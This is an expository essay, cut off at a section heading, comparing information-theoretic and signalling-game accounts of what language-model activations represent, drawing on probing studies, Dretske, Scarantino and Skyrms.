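# Whether the representations learned by language models carry meaning as information or as signals

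## What the question means and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text into lists of numbers, transforms them in stages, and uses the last of them to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers who study these internal numbers say that they "represent" things, such as a place, the position on a game board or the truth of a statement. Two competing accounts explain what that word commits them to. The information-theoretic account ties what an internal state represents to its statistical dependence on other things, measurable in bits. The signalling account ties it to how the state arises, how the rest of the system uses it and what keeps that arrangement in place, much as the meaning of an alarm call depends on the animals that give it and the animals that run in response. The accounts often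 agree, but they differ over states that carry information with no effect on the system and over states that are false.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a corpus of chatbot conversations and added an instruction to each one to sign off with a certain name. They assigned the names at random from the most common men's and women's names in the 1990 US Census. They ran the requests through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, recorded its internal numbers, and trained a probe (a small classifier) to tell from those numbers alone whether the name was a man's or a woman's. At its best, the probe was right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

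"The model represents gender" might mean only that numbers inside the model vary with the gender of a name. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) call this "representation as information" in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. In their example, a person's heart rate represents their excitement in the same sense. A stricter usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could readily extract. The strictest usage they describe requires that later stages actually use the information.

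The names fail that last test on the evidence so far. Van Koevering and Field found that the gender of the sign-off name had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or wording of the replies, and they conclude that the network encodes the name's gender without routing it to the output. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the encoding and the lack of effect may have been found in different models. The internal measurements came from Llama, but according to a footnote, the behavioural results came from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated.

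A probe can also succeed because the attribute is easy to detect in the text itself. Chen and colleagues (2024) published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98% accuracy. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short strings from the same conversations, with no access to the model, and it reached 92 to 98%. Garg concludes that the probe scores leave open whether the model represents its user's gender.

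### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 28 layers, and each list holds 3,072 numbers. An activation is the list that the network computes at one layer and one position in the text.

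Within a layer, one step (attention) brings in material from earlier positions in the text, and another processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the position's existing list of numbers instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, so a late layer can in principle use what an early layer wrote, provided nothing in between has cancelled it.

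Van Koevering and Field averaged the activations over all positions of a prompt and trained a separate probe at each layer. Probe accuracy was no better than chance on the embeddings alone, peaked at layer 5, and stayed between 61 and 68% for most later layers. The name was in the prompt, so anyone with the list of names could have classified it without error. A low score at one layer may therefore reflect the limits of the probe or the averaging rather than an absence of information.

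They also rewrote every request in two styles. One used features that sociolinguists associate with women's writing, namely hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I" and adjectives such as "lovely". The other avoided them. On these requests, the probe reached 96.2% at the first layer and 98.8% at the fifth. The replies were also plainer and less formal when the request had the features associated with women.

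### Entropy and mutual information

To compare such results on one scale, information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, supplies a convenient case. A red deer stag faces a rival who is either strong or weak, and before hearing him the stag has no reason to favour either. The entropy of a variable $X$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x),$$

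which for two equally likely outcomes comes to exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. If nine rivals in ten were strong, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because the stag could guess well without listening.

Now the rival roars. In Stegmann's illustrative figures, strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak stags only 5% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a frequent roar cuts the probability that the rival is weak from 50% to about 6%, and an infrequent roar raises it to about 83%. The uncertainty that remains is 0.32 bits in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Frequent roars make up 42.5% of the total, so the average remainder is 0.52 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the average uncertainty after:

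$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here that is 1 − 0.52, or 0.48 bits. The roar removes about half of what the stag did not know.

The same arithmetic applies to the probes. If the two classes are equally common and the probe errs equally often in both directions, an accuracy of 71.7% amounts to 0.14 bits about the gender of the name, and 98.8% to 0.91 bits about the style. Both figures are lower bounds on the information the activations carry, since a better probe might extract more.

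Mutual information is symmetrical, so a stag's roar carries as many bits about the stag's strength as the strength carries about the roar. Baker and colleagues list this symmetry among the drawbacks of using "represent" in a purely informational sense. In that sense, causes and effects represent each other, so green leaves represent past sunlight and the sunlight represents the leaves.

### Vehicle and content

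Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical thing, such as a sound, a pulse of light, or 3,072 numbers in a computer's memory. The content is what the vehicle is about. Different vehicles can share a content, as an experiment with wild Diana monkeys suggests. Stegmann recounts how Zuberbühler and colleagues played female monkeys the males' eagle alarm call for five minutes, until the females stopped reacting, and then played an eagle's shriek. The females stayed quiet, although the two sounds are nothing alike. Females who had instead grown used to the leopard alarm call reacted strongly to the shriek.

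The number of bits in a signalling system does not determine the content of its signals. Stegmann illustrates this with hermit crabs, which raise a claw or a leg at intruders. In 1965 Hazlett and Bossert counted 6,138 such displays and computed the entropy of the whole repertoire from the frequency of each type. That entropy is an average over the repertoire, so a raised claw and a raised leg have the same value even if only one of them threatens attack.

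Mutual information is more specific because it always concerns a particular variable, but it leaves open which variable to choose. An activation that depends on a woman's name also depends on the name's letters, how common it is and, in ordinary correspondence, the writer's gender. Van Koevering and Field assigned names at random in their experiment, so a name carried no information about the real writer's gender. On the information-theoretic account, the same state in the same model therefore represents the writer's gender in one collection of texts and not in another. A defender of the account can accept this and specify the collection, but a critic will reply that the content of a state should not change whenever someone assembles a new dataset.

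Falsehood raises a further difficulty. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image and then reaches left for an object on the right. The flip is perfectly regular, so the person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as they did before. Yet it is natural to say that those states are wrong. Calling a state wrong requires a standard for what it is supposed to be about, and statistical dependence alone does not supply one.

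The signalling account bases that standard on the roles of sender and receiver. A male firefly (the sender) emits a pulse of light (the signal), a female (the receiver) answers it, and the male then approaches. Biologists call something a signal only if it evolved because of its effect on receivers, and a cue if it informs others without having evolved to do so. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to warn off predators, which makes it a signal. Its click rate rises with the snake's body temperature, and ground squirrels grow more vigilant when they hear a warm snake, which is more agile and dangerous than a cold one. The click rate is a cue, because the squirrels use the information but the snake gains nothing by revealing its temperature.

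### Transmitting, compressing and signalling

With these terms one can separate three claims that the phrase "the model represents the writer's gender" tends to run together.

To say that a model transmits meaning is to claim that the same content is preserved across its layers. For example, when a prompt implies that the writer is a woman, an early layer adds this to the residual stream, and later layers use it as a fact about the writer. For the claim to be true, the activation must have a definite content, which it keeps even when the implication is mistaken. If a man signs as Mary, the activation still represents the writer as a woman, so it is false and not just less informative.

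A language model compresses text by keeping some distinctions and dropping others, ideally those that make no difference to the next token. If it does this, information about some variables, measured in bits, should persist through the layers while information about others disappears. This would not show whether later layers use the information that persists, and a compressed state is neither true nor false. The claim that the model compresses *meaning* adds that the distinctions it keeps are the ones that matter to what the text means, which a count of bits cannot establish on its own.

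The third view is that the model merely signals. One part of the network produces a state under certain conditions, another part responds to it, and training has preserved the pairing because it improved the model's predictions. In that case, changing the state should change the output, and what the state is about depends on why the pairing improved predictions. The model "merely" signals in that no later layer has to recover a thought about the writer, just as the female firefly can flash back without thinking "a male is near."

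The name leaves at least 0.14 bits in Llama's activations but has no known effect on replies, which supports compression at most. The style leaves more information and does affect replies, so it is a better candidate for a signal. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. They may be right, but a model might equally answer a casual request in a plainer register whoever wrote it. Their result with the names counts somewhat against the proxy reading, because a model that adjusted its replies to the writer's gender should also respond to an explicit woman's name. Mutual information cannot settle which reading is correct where style and gender are correlated. Under the signalling account, the question does have an answer, which depends on which of the two dependences explains why training preserved the response.

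### Where the contrast comes from

Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948, deliberately left meaning out of it. His problem was to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. He granted that messages often refer to things, but he considered this irrelevant to the engineering. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to the theory, said that a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equal in information (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*). In *The Mathematics of Communication*, Weaver (1949) added a semantic problem and a problem of effectiveness to the technical one. The problem of effectiveness is whether the message leads to the desired conduct in the receiver. He also said that communication which does not affect conduct has no provable effect at all, which points towards the signalling account.

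The philosopher David Lewis supplied the missing theory of meaning in *Convention* (1969). Words seem to get their meanings by agreement, but people could hardly have used words to reach the first agreement. Lewis described a sender who can see the situation and a receiver who can act but cannot see it. Both want the act to suit the situation. If there are two situations and two signals, either signal could stand for either situation. Once the sender and receiver settle on a pairing, neither has a reason to depart from it, and the signals have acquired a meaning without anyone stating it. This result depends on their common interest.

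In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked that assumption in "Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?". Searcy and Nowicki (2005) trace the dispute in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*. Dawkins and Krebs portrayed earlier students of animal behaviour as believing that clear and informative signals serve both parties. They argued that natural selection favours behaviour that benefits the animal performing it, so we should expect senders to induce whatever response suits them. Any information senders shared was likely to be false, and Dawkins and Krebs thought it "probably better to abandon the concept of information altogether".

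Critics replied that this leaves the receivers' behaviour unexplained. If a signal gives receivers no useful information on average, selection will favour those that ignore it. Senders would then gain nothing by signalling, and signalling should disappear, yet it is widespread among animals. Krebs and Dawkins conceded in 1984 that receivers evolve to predict senders' behaviour from regularities in it. Other biologists looked for what keeps signals honest. In 1990 Alan Grafen showed with a mathematical model that honest signalling can be stable when a strong display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one.

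The argument from disappearance has limits. Defenders of the manipulation view reply that receivers may never catch up in an arms race with senders, and that influence need not harm the receiver. Their favourite case, Stegmann reports, is a group of Central and South American frogs in which some males add a "chuck" to their mating call. Females seem to have preferred calls with chucks before any male produced them, so the chuck may have spread by exploiting a bias in the females' hearing.

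The argument also allows some signals to be false. Searcy and Nowicki require only that a signal be honest on average, meaning that receivers do better by heeding it than by ignoring it. If a monkey gives an alarm call when no predator is near and the others flee, the call is deceptive if the caller benefits from their fleeing, and an error otherwise.

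## Theory: what information theory says a representation contains

On the information-theoretic account, a signal can have content even if nobody benefits from it or notices it. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank because the needle's position depends on the fuel, whether or not the driver looks. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, made this idea precise. He wanted to explain how some physical systems come to interpret things, so he could not assume an interpreter from the start. He argued that information existed before minds and that minds developed out of it.

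The same reasoning applies to a language model. Its activations depend on the text through fixed arithmetic, and researchers can estimate that dependence in bits from samples. They can agree on the number even if they disagree about whether the model understands anything.

### Dretske's condition

A count of bits was only a starting point for Dretske, because it is an average over everything a source might send. Nobody can average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. He therefore defined the content of a single signal. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

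$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{while} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows. A chess player who learns that an opponent's knight did not move to one square also learns that it moved to another, provided the player knows that pieces block every other square it could reach. The dependence must also be lawful. If two rooms are both at 72°F, the thermometer in one of them carries information about that room only, because the temperature of the other makes no difference to its reading.

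Dretske required a probability of exactly 1 because a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that an animal is large and 0.91 probable that it is fierce, but only 0.83 probable that it is both. Information could be lost in copying too, because a copy of a copy could fall below the threshold even though each step met it. Dretske also wanted information to be good enough for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red.

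A signal that meets the condition carries many pieces of information at once. A sound that carries the information that a doorbell is ringing will typically also carry the information that someone is pressing the button. *Information and Content* contrasts this with belief, since a person can believe that the bell is ringing without having any belief about the button. None of the information can be false, because for Dretske false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

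### Weaker conditions

Taken literally, the requirement rules out most real signals, because gauges stick and wires break. Dretske replied that information always flows against a background of conditions that we treat as stable, such as the elasticity of a voltmeter's spring. He conceded that the choice of these conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, objected that many everyday sources of error are not part of any such background. For example, children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so the probability of a visitor given the ring is below 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, also thought the requirement was mistaken, but not that this undermined Dretske's general plan.

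On Scarantino's own account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state relative to some background data. The amount is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{state} \mid \text{signal, data})}{P(\text{state} \mid \text{data})},$$

which is positive if the signal raises the probability and negative if it lowers it. The average of this quantity over all pairs of signals and states is the mutual information. Scarantino includes the final probability in the content as well, because a signal can raise a probability a great deal and still leave it low. If a test result raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10%, it carries 3.3 bits in favour of the disease, which the patient still probably does not have.

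Scarantino takes an example from Dretske in which a source has four equally likely states, and a signal changes their probabilities to 0.07, 0.80, 0.07 and 0.06. Dretske would say the signal carries the information that the source is probably in the second state. Scarantino would add that the signal counts 1.68 bits in favour of that state and about 2 bits against each of the others.

This makes information relative to the background data, as we saw with the gender of a sign-off name when Van Koevering and Field assigned names at random. Scarantino accepts that information then no longer exists independently of every possible interpreter, but he keeps a weaker kind of objectivity, in which nobody's opinion affects the result once someone has specified the data. He quotes Dretske's comparison with weight, which is not subjective just because people weigh less on the moon. The comparison is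 limited because people who ask about weight normally have the earth in mind, whereas a language model receives texts of every kind and has no obvious default.

The weaker conditions don't allow for false content either. In Stegmann's deer example, frequent roaring makes it about 94% probable that a rival is strong. A weak stag misleads listeners when he roars frequently, but the content of his roar, that he is strong with a probability of about 94%, is still correct.

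### The inverted code

The gap between carrying information and being right is easiest to see with two values. Let a state in a network be 1 or 0, let the world be in one of two equally likely conditions, also labelled 1 and 0, and let the two match 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Before looking at the state, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the world. Afterwards the observer has

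$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

so the state carries 0.531 bits. Now invert the code, so that the state matches the world only 10% of the time. The formula has the same two terms in the opposite order, and the answer is again 0.531 bits.

A receiver who knows about the inversion loses nothing, but one who still expects the original code is wrong 90% of the time. That receiver would do better with a state that carried no information, because guessing is wrong only half the time. Making the inverted code more reliable increases the receiver's errors. If the state never matches the world, it carries a full bit and the receiver is wrong every time.

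A defender of the account can answer that the inversion preserves the total information but swaps the contents of the signals. On Scarantino's measure, a 1 in the original code counts 0.85 bits for condition 1 and 2.32 bits against condition 0. After the inversion, it counts 0.85 bits for condition 0 and 2.32 bits against condition 1. That is correct, but it means that the inverted signals are as accurate as the original ones and that only the receiver is mistaken. Anyone who wants to say that the signals themselves are now wrong must accept that what a 1 means depends partly on the receiver's expectations or the purpose of the code.

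*A theory of interaction semantics* (Reich, 2022) also distinguishes information from meaning. Reich argues that information theory concerns which physical states a system can tell apart, and that the people describing those states choose their labels by convention. A theory of meaning must therefore give the same answer when the states are consistently renamed. Renaming 1 and 0 for both sender and receiver changes nothing, but inverting the code for the sender alone ruins the exchange. Reich concludes that systems transport information, but that meaning arises only when the receiving system processes it.

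### The data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality limits what processing can do to information. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the text, and $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ the activations of successive layers, with all positions in a layer taken together. The model computes $Z_1$ from the text and every later layer from the one before it. Then

$$I(W;X) \ge I(W;Z_1) \ge \dots \ge I(W;Z_n).$$

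To see why, split the information that two neighbouring layers jointly carry about $W$ in two ways:

$$I(W;Z_1,Z_2) = I(W;Z_1) + I(W;Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(W;Z_2) + I(W;Z_1 \mid Z_2).$$

$Z_2$ can be computed from $Z_1$, so it adds no information about $W$ once $Z_1$ is known, and $I(W;Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0$. The chain rule then gives $I(W;Z_1) = I(W;Z_2) + I(W;Z_1 \mid Z_2)$. The last term cannot be negative, so $Z_1$ carries at least as much information about $W$ as $Z_2$ does. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies this argument to the successive layers of a deterministic model. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes how information is lost when different messages converge on the same message and no later step can separate them.

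No layer, then, holds more information about the text than the text itself, or more information about anything else than the text provides. This is true even when a model processes "the capital of France" and computes a state for Paris, which the text does not mention. The model's information about geography is in its weights, which are fixed after training and so are the same for every text. The weights correspond to Dretske's $k$. For a reader who knows the geography, the phrase already carries the information that the city is Paris.

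Van Koevering and Field's probe scores rise between the embeddings and the fifth layer. This does not violate the inequality either, because the inequality limits the information in a whole layer, while the scores measure what a probe could extract from an average.

The inequality allows information to be lost, but an ordinary language model may lose none. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. The distance between the two activations is a function of the model's weights, and this function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two different prompts, some weights produce different activations, which rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside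 that set with probability 1, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it.

Engineers can still create exceptions, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding or by rounding the activations. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons on six models. They also recovered exact prompts from the activations at every position of a layer. Their algorithm starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the activation there, and moves to the next position. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) therefore describes stored activations as a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input.

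This result is awkward for the information-theoretic account. If the last activation determines the whole prompt, it meets Dretske's condition for every fact that the prompt settles, from the name at the bottom of a letter to whether the number of commas is even. Each layer taken as a whole also meets it, so the account gives no reason to say that one layer represents the name and another does not. Layers can still differ in how much computation it takes to extract the information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) argues that in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the activations determine the input and the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

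Mutual information is also hard to measure in a network without randomness. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warns that in such a network, mutual information with the input can be infinite when the inputs are continuous, and constant or otherwise uninformative when there are finitely many inputs. Researchers often sort activations into bins to get a usable number, but that number may reflect how closely the activations cluster rather than how much information the network has lost.

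### The disjunction problem

If a state carries so much information, it is unclear which part of it could make the state false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty in 1987, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to machine learning. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs when a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. The pattern depends on both animals, even though we would naturally say that it represents a dog and that the horse causes an error.

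Under Dretske's condition, the pattern carries the information that there is either a dog or a horse in poor light, because that is true every time the pattern occurs. It does not carry the information that a dog is present, because sometimes the animal is a horse. If the content is "either a dog or a horse in poor light", the person's brain has made no mistake when the animal is a horse. The probabilistic versions give the content as "probably a dog, possibly a horse", which is equally accurate whether the animal is a dog or a horse.

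Landau and Keren use the argument against the claim that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Researchers test for convergence by giving two models the same inputs and measuring how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs. If the two sets of similarities agree, they call the models aligned. Landau and Keren argue that this agreement cannot determine what the activations are about. The inverted code supports their argument, because swapping every 1 and 0 leaves the similarity of every pair unchanged. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models allow more chance correlation and that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for it.

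Dretske's own solution was that a state's meaning depends on its history. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use blue to carry that information, and it still means water if a careless mapmaker puts it on dry land. He thought learning gives structures in the brain their meaning in a similar way. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's brain responds to birds. If the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, that structure still means "bird", so the child has a false belief.

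Dretske saw that this needed a further safeguard. All water contains oxygen, so a child who learns to recognise water has also been trained on things that contain oxygen. His answer was to test the child on rust or air, which the child will not treat as water. But the same test gives the wrong result for the aeroplane. The child responds to it as if it were a bird, which suggests that the child has learned "bird or aeroplane". To count that response as a mistake, one must appeal to what the training was for. This is a teleosemantic answer, and it relies on more than the statistical dependence.

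### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues arrange their three senses of "represent" as levels: information at Level 1, useful or usable information at Level 2, and information that the system actually uses at Level 3. A rat's brain may carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls, which is irrelevant to finding the way through but useful to a rat that wants to climb out. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but it needs much more processing to be usable. Later stages of vision cannot add to this information, by the data-processing inequality, but they can make more of it usable, so processing can add to what a system represents at Level 2.

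At Level 2, a representation can also be wrong. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, then at Level 1 it would represent "face or outlet" and would be right each time. At Level 2, if its task is to identify other humans, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. This solves the disjunction problem only for someone who has already decided what the task is, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 can't settle disagreements about that.

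At Level 1, nothing is wrong with the visual states of the person in prism glasses. At Level 3, Baker and colleagues describe the error as a kind of misuse, because the information about the object's position is present, relevant and usable, but the wearer does not use it properly when reaching. The wearer is like the receiver who has not heard that the code is inverted. Practice can later correct the reach without changing the visual states.

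Evidence that a system uses a representation does not always settle what it represents, either. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps produce the frog's strike at prey, but they still dispute whether its activity represents food or small moving objects. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they recommend that researchers say which one they mean. In a small, informal poll of visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their publications, and none placed it lower. This suggests that a published claim about what a network "represents" may rest on weaker evidence than its author's idea of representation requires.

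### Whether communication theory leaves out content

Despite these difficulties, Shannon's theory has some bearing on content, because it distinguishes messages from signals. In Shannon's system, a source produces a message, which is a string of symbols. An encoder turns the string into a signal, and a decoder rebuilds the string from it. Shannon's remark that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering applies only to the string, which may be a love letter or gibberish. The decoder can succeed only if each signal stands for a particular string. Dretske overlooked this distinction when he held that the theory does not deal with information in the ordinary sense because it deals in averages.

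If the encoder sends 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the signal 101 represents heads, tails, heads, and a decoder that prints anything else has made an error. Communication engineers also talk about signals this way. Shannon wrote that short codes represent probable messages, and textbooks explain entropy as the average number of bits needed to describe what a source produces, which makes sense only if the bits are about the source.

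Mutual information cannot provide this relation, since it is the same for a signal and a cue. One of information theory's main theorems establishes how accurately a decoder can recover messages through a noisy channel if the encoder uses a good code, and rate-distortion theory covers cases in which some error is acceptable. Both require a sender that can adjust its signals to suit a receiver, so they do not apply to the click rate of a rattlesnake, because nothing adjusts the rattle to help the squirrels. John Kelly proved a theorem in 1956 that does apply to cues. It shows that mutual information sets an upper limit on how much a receiver can improve its performance by using them. The limit is the same for the inverted code, but a receiver with the wrong code performs far below it.

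Communication theory therefore does deal with content, but the content comes from the code, not the correlation. A 1 means heads because an engineer designed the encoder and decoder to work together. If the encoder begins to send 0 for heads, its signals are false by the standard of that design, however many bits they carry. This is close to the signalling account, with a shared design in place of a shared interest. No engineer wrote a codebook for the layers of a language model, so the argument applies to them only if training can coordinate them the way an engineer coordinates an encoder and decoder.

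## Theory: what signalling games say a representation means

In a signalling game, a sender and a receiver come to share a code that nobody wrote in advance, because both benefit from sharing it. On the signalling account, this shared practice gives the signals their content.

### The Lewis game

In the notation of Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, a signalling game is a list of seven things:

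$$\Sigma = \langle S, M, A, P, \sigma, \rho, u \rangle.$$

A signalling game has a set $S$ of states of the world, a set $M$ of signals and a set $A$ of acts. $P$ gives the probability of each state. The sender's strategy $\sigma$ determines which signal to send in each state, and the receiver's strategy $\rho$ determines which act to perform in response to each signal. Either strategy may involve chance. The payoff $u$ depends on the state and the act. In the basic game, signals affect the payoff only through the acts they lead to.

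Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, give the example of a man who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. If it is, he brings an umbrella. To remove the help that words give, suppose that she can only let his phone ring once or twice. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, and both partners get 1 if he has an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. Each partner has four strategies that leave nothing to chance, with these average payoffs:

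| Her strategy | Umbrella on one ring only | Umbrella on two rings only | Always umbrella | Never umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ring for rain, two for sun | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two rings for rain, one for sun | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always two rings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lewis called the two combinations that pay 1 signalling systems. One ring means rain in one of them and sunshine in the other, and nothing about the rings favours either code. Once the couple have settled on a code, whoever departs from it alone makes both of them worse off. Game theorists call this a strict Nash equilibrium. (In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player who changes strategy alone gains nothing but may lose nothing either.)

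The couple can also get stuck in what is called a pooling equilibrium. If she always rings once and he always brings an umbrella, they get 0.5. Neither can do better by changing alone, because he ignores the rings and she rings once whatever the weather. If it rained nine days in ten, always bringing an umbrella would get them 0.9, and a code could add at most 0.1.

With three states, signals and acts, a code can also work only in part. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes one such case, a partial pooling equilibrium. The sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for both state 2 and state 3, and never uses the third signal. The receiver responds to the ambiguous signal with the act that suits state 3. If the states are equally likely, the pair succeed two times in three, and neither can do better by changing alone.

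### From rational choice to evolution and learning

Lewis's players choose rationally and know what to expect of each other. Godfrey-Smith (2012) points out in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that this presupposes agents whose thoughts already have content. The philosopher Brian Skyrms removed that assumption by replacing rational choice with natural selection or trial-and-error learning. In *Signals* (2008), he uses a standard model of selection called the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average.

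Imagine many senders and receivers who meet at random. Let $x$ be the share of senders who ring once for rain, while the rest ring twice for rain. Let $y$ be the share of receivers who bring an umbrella on one ring, while the rest do so on two. A sender who rings once for rain succeeds with probability $y$, and one with the opposite code succeeds with probability $1-y$. The dynamics then become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

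If more than half the receivers use one code, the senders who match it multiply, which in turn favours the matching receivers. If senders and receivers were each split exactly in half between the two codes, the population would stay that way, but the slightest disturbance would push it towards one of them. Almost every starting point leads to a signalling system, and the starting point alone determines which one.

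In Skyrms's model of learning, the players need even less intelligence. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls for the different signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls for the different acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. If the act suits the state, both players add another ball of the kind they drew. Skyrms reports a proof that, with two equally likely states, this process reaches a signalling system with probability 1.

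Success is less certain in other games. Skyrms notes that when one of two states is much more probable than the other, some populations evolve to pooling and stay there. With three states, some end at partial pooling even if all the states are equally likely. Mistakes can help by pushing a population out of a poor arrangement. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which children learned signals from their parents. Many populations stabilised at partial pooling, but fewer did so as learning errors became more common. Populations can also get stuck when signalling and listening reduce payoffs. In one of Skyrms's examples, the rarer of two states has a probability of 1/3, sending one signal reduces the payoff by 0.3, and listening reduces it by 0.1. Always sending the signal that carries no penalty and never listening is then a strict equilibrium,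 so selection holds the population there. Selection for success can therefore produce a code without a designer, but it may also leave signals that distinguish fewer states than they could.

### Skyrms's measure of content

Lewis did not use information theory. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, compared word counts in his book and in the published version of Skyrms's. "Information" appears 11 times in Lewis and 358 times in Skyrms, while "coordination" appears 138 times in Lewis and 7 times in Skyrms. They think this change of emphasis made it easy to confuse signalling with transmitting information.

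For Skyrms, the content of a signal $m$ is a list, or vector, with one entry for each state:

$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{P(s_1\mid m)}{P(s_1)},\ \log_2\frac{P(s_2\mid m)}{P(s_2)},\ \dots \right\rangle.$$

The entries are the log ratios that Scarantino used. Suppose the wife sometimes misjudges the weather, so that one ring raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of sunshine from 0.5 to 0.1. The content of one ring is then ⟨0.85, −2.32⟩. Weighting each entry by the new probability of its state gives the amount of information in the signal:

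$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times (-2.32) = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones.

Skyrms's measure belongs to the information-theoretic account, although he applies it to signalling games. It depends on the sender's strategy and the probabilities of the states, so it would not change even if the receiver chose the worst possible action every time. Isaac (2018) argues that a theory of content like this was already implicit in standard information theory. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, goes further and calls the way signalling games model communication "perfectly isomorphic" to the way information theory models information processing. The two accounts share a description of how signals vary with the world, but they differ on whether the consequences of using a signal also help to fix its content.

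Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how far the probabilities have moved. Scarantino included the final probability in the content for a similar reason. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the content might be the list of new probabilities, ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩. The distance between this content and the truth would then be $-\log_2$ of the probability of the actual state given the signal. For one ring, that is 0.15 bits if it is raining and 3.32 bits if it is sunny.

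Averaged over many uses, inaccuracy in this sense is missing information, even though the measure makes a single signal more or less accurate and so seems to bring in error without any appeal to payoffs. One ring comes with rain nine times in ten, so its average distance from the truth is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty that the signal leaves.

Signals also carry information about acts. If the husband always takes an umbrella after one ring and never after two, and the two signals are equally common, one ring raises the probability that he takes an umbrella from 0.5 to 1 and so carries 1 bit about what he will do. The sender's strategy determines what a signal indicates about states, while the receiver's strategy determines what it indicates about acts. Skyrms notes that both kinds of information can be at their maximum even if the receiver always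 does the wrong thing. He therefore says that information about the state is perfectly transmitted only if the receiver does what he would have done if he had seen the state himself. This standard depends on what the receiver wants, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

### Why none of these signals can be false

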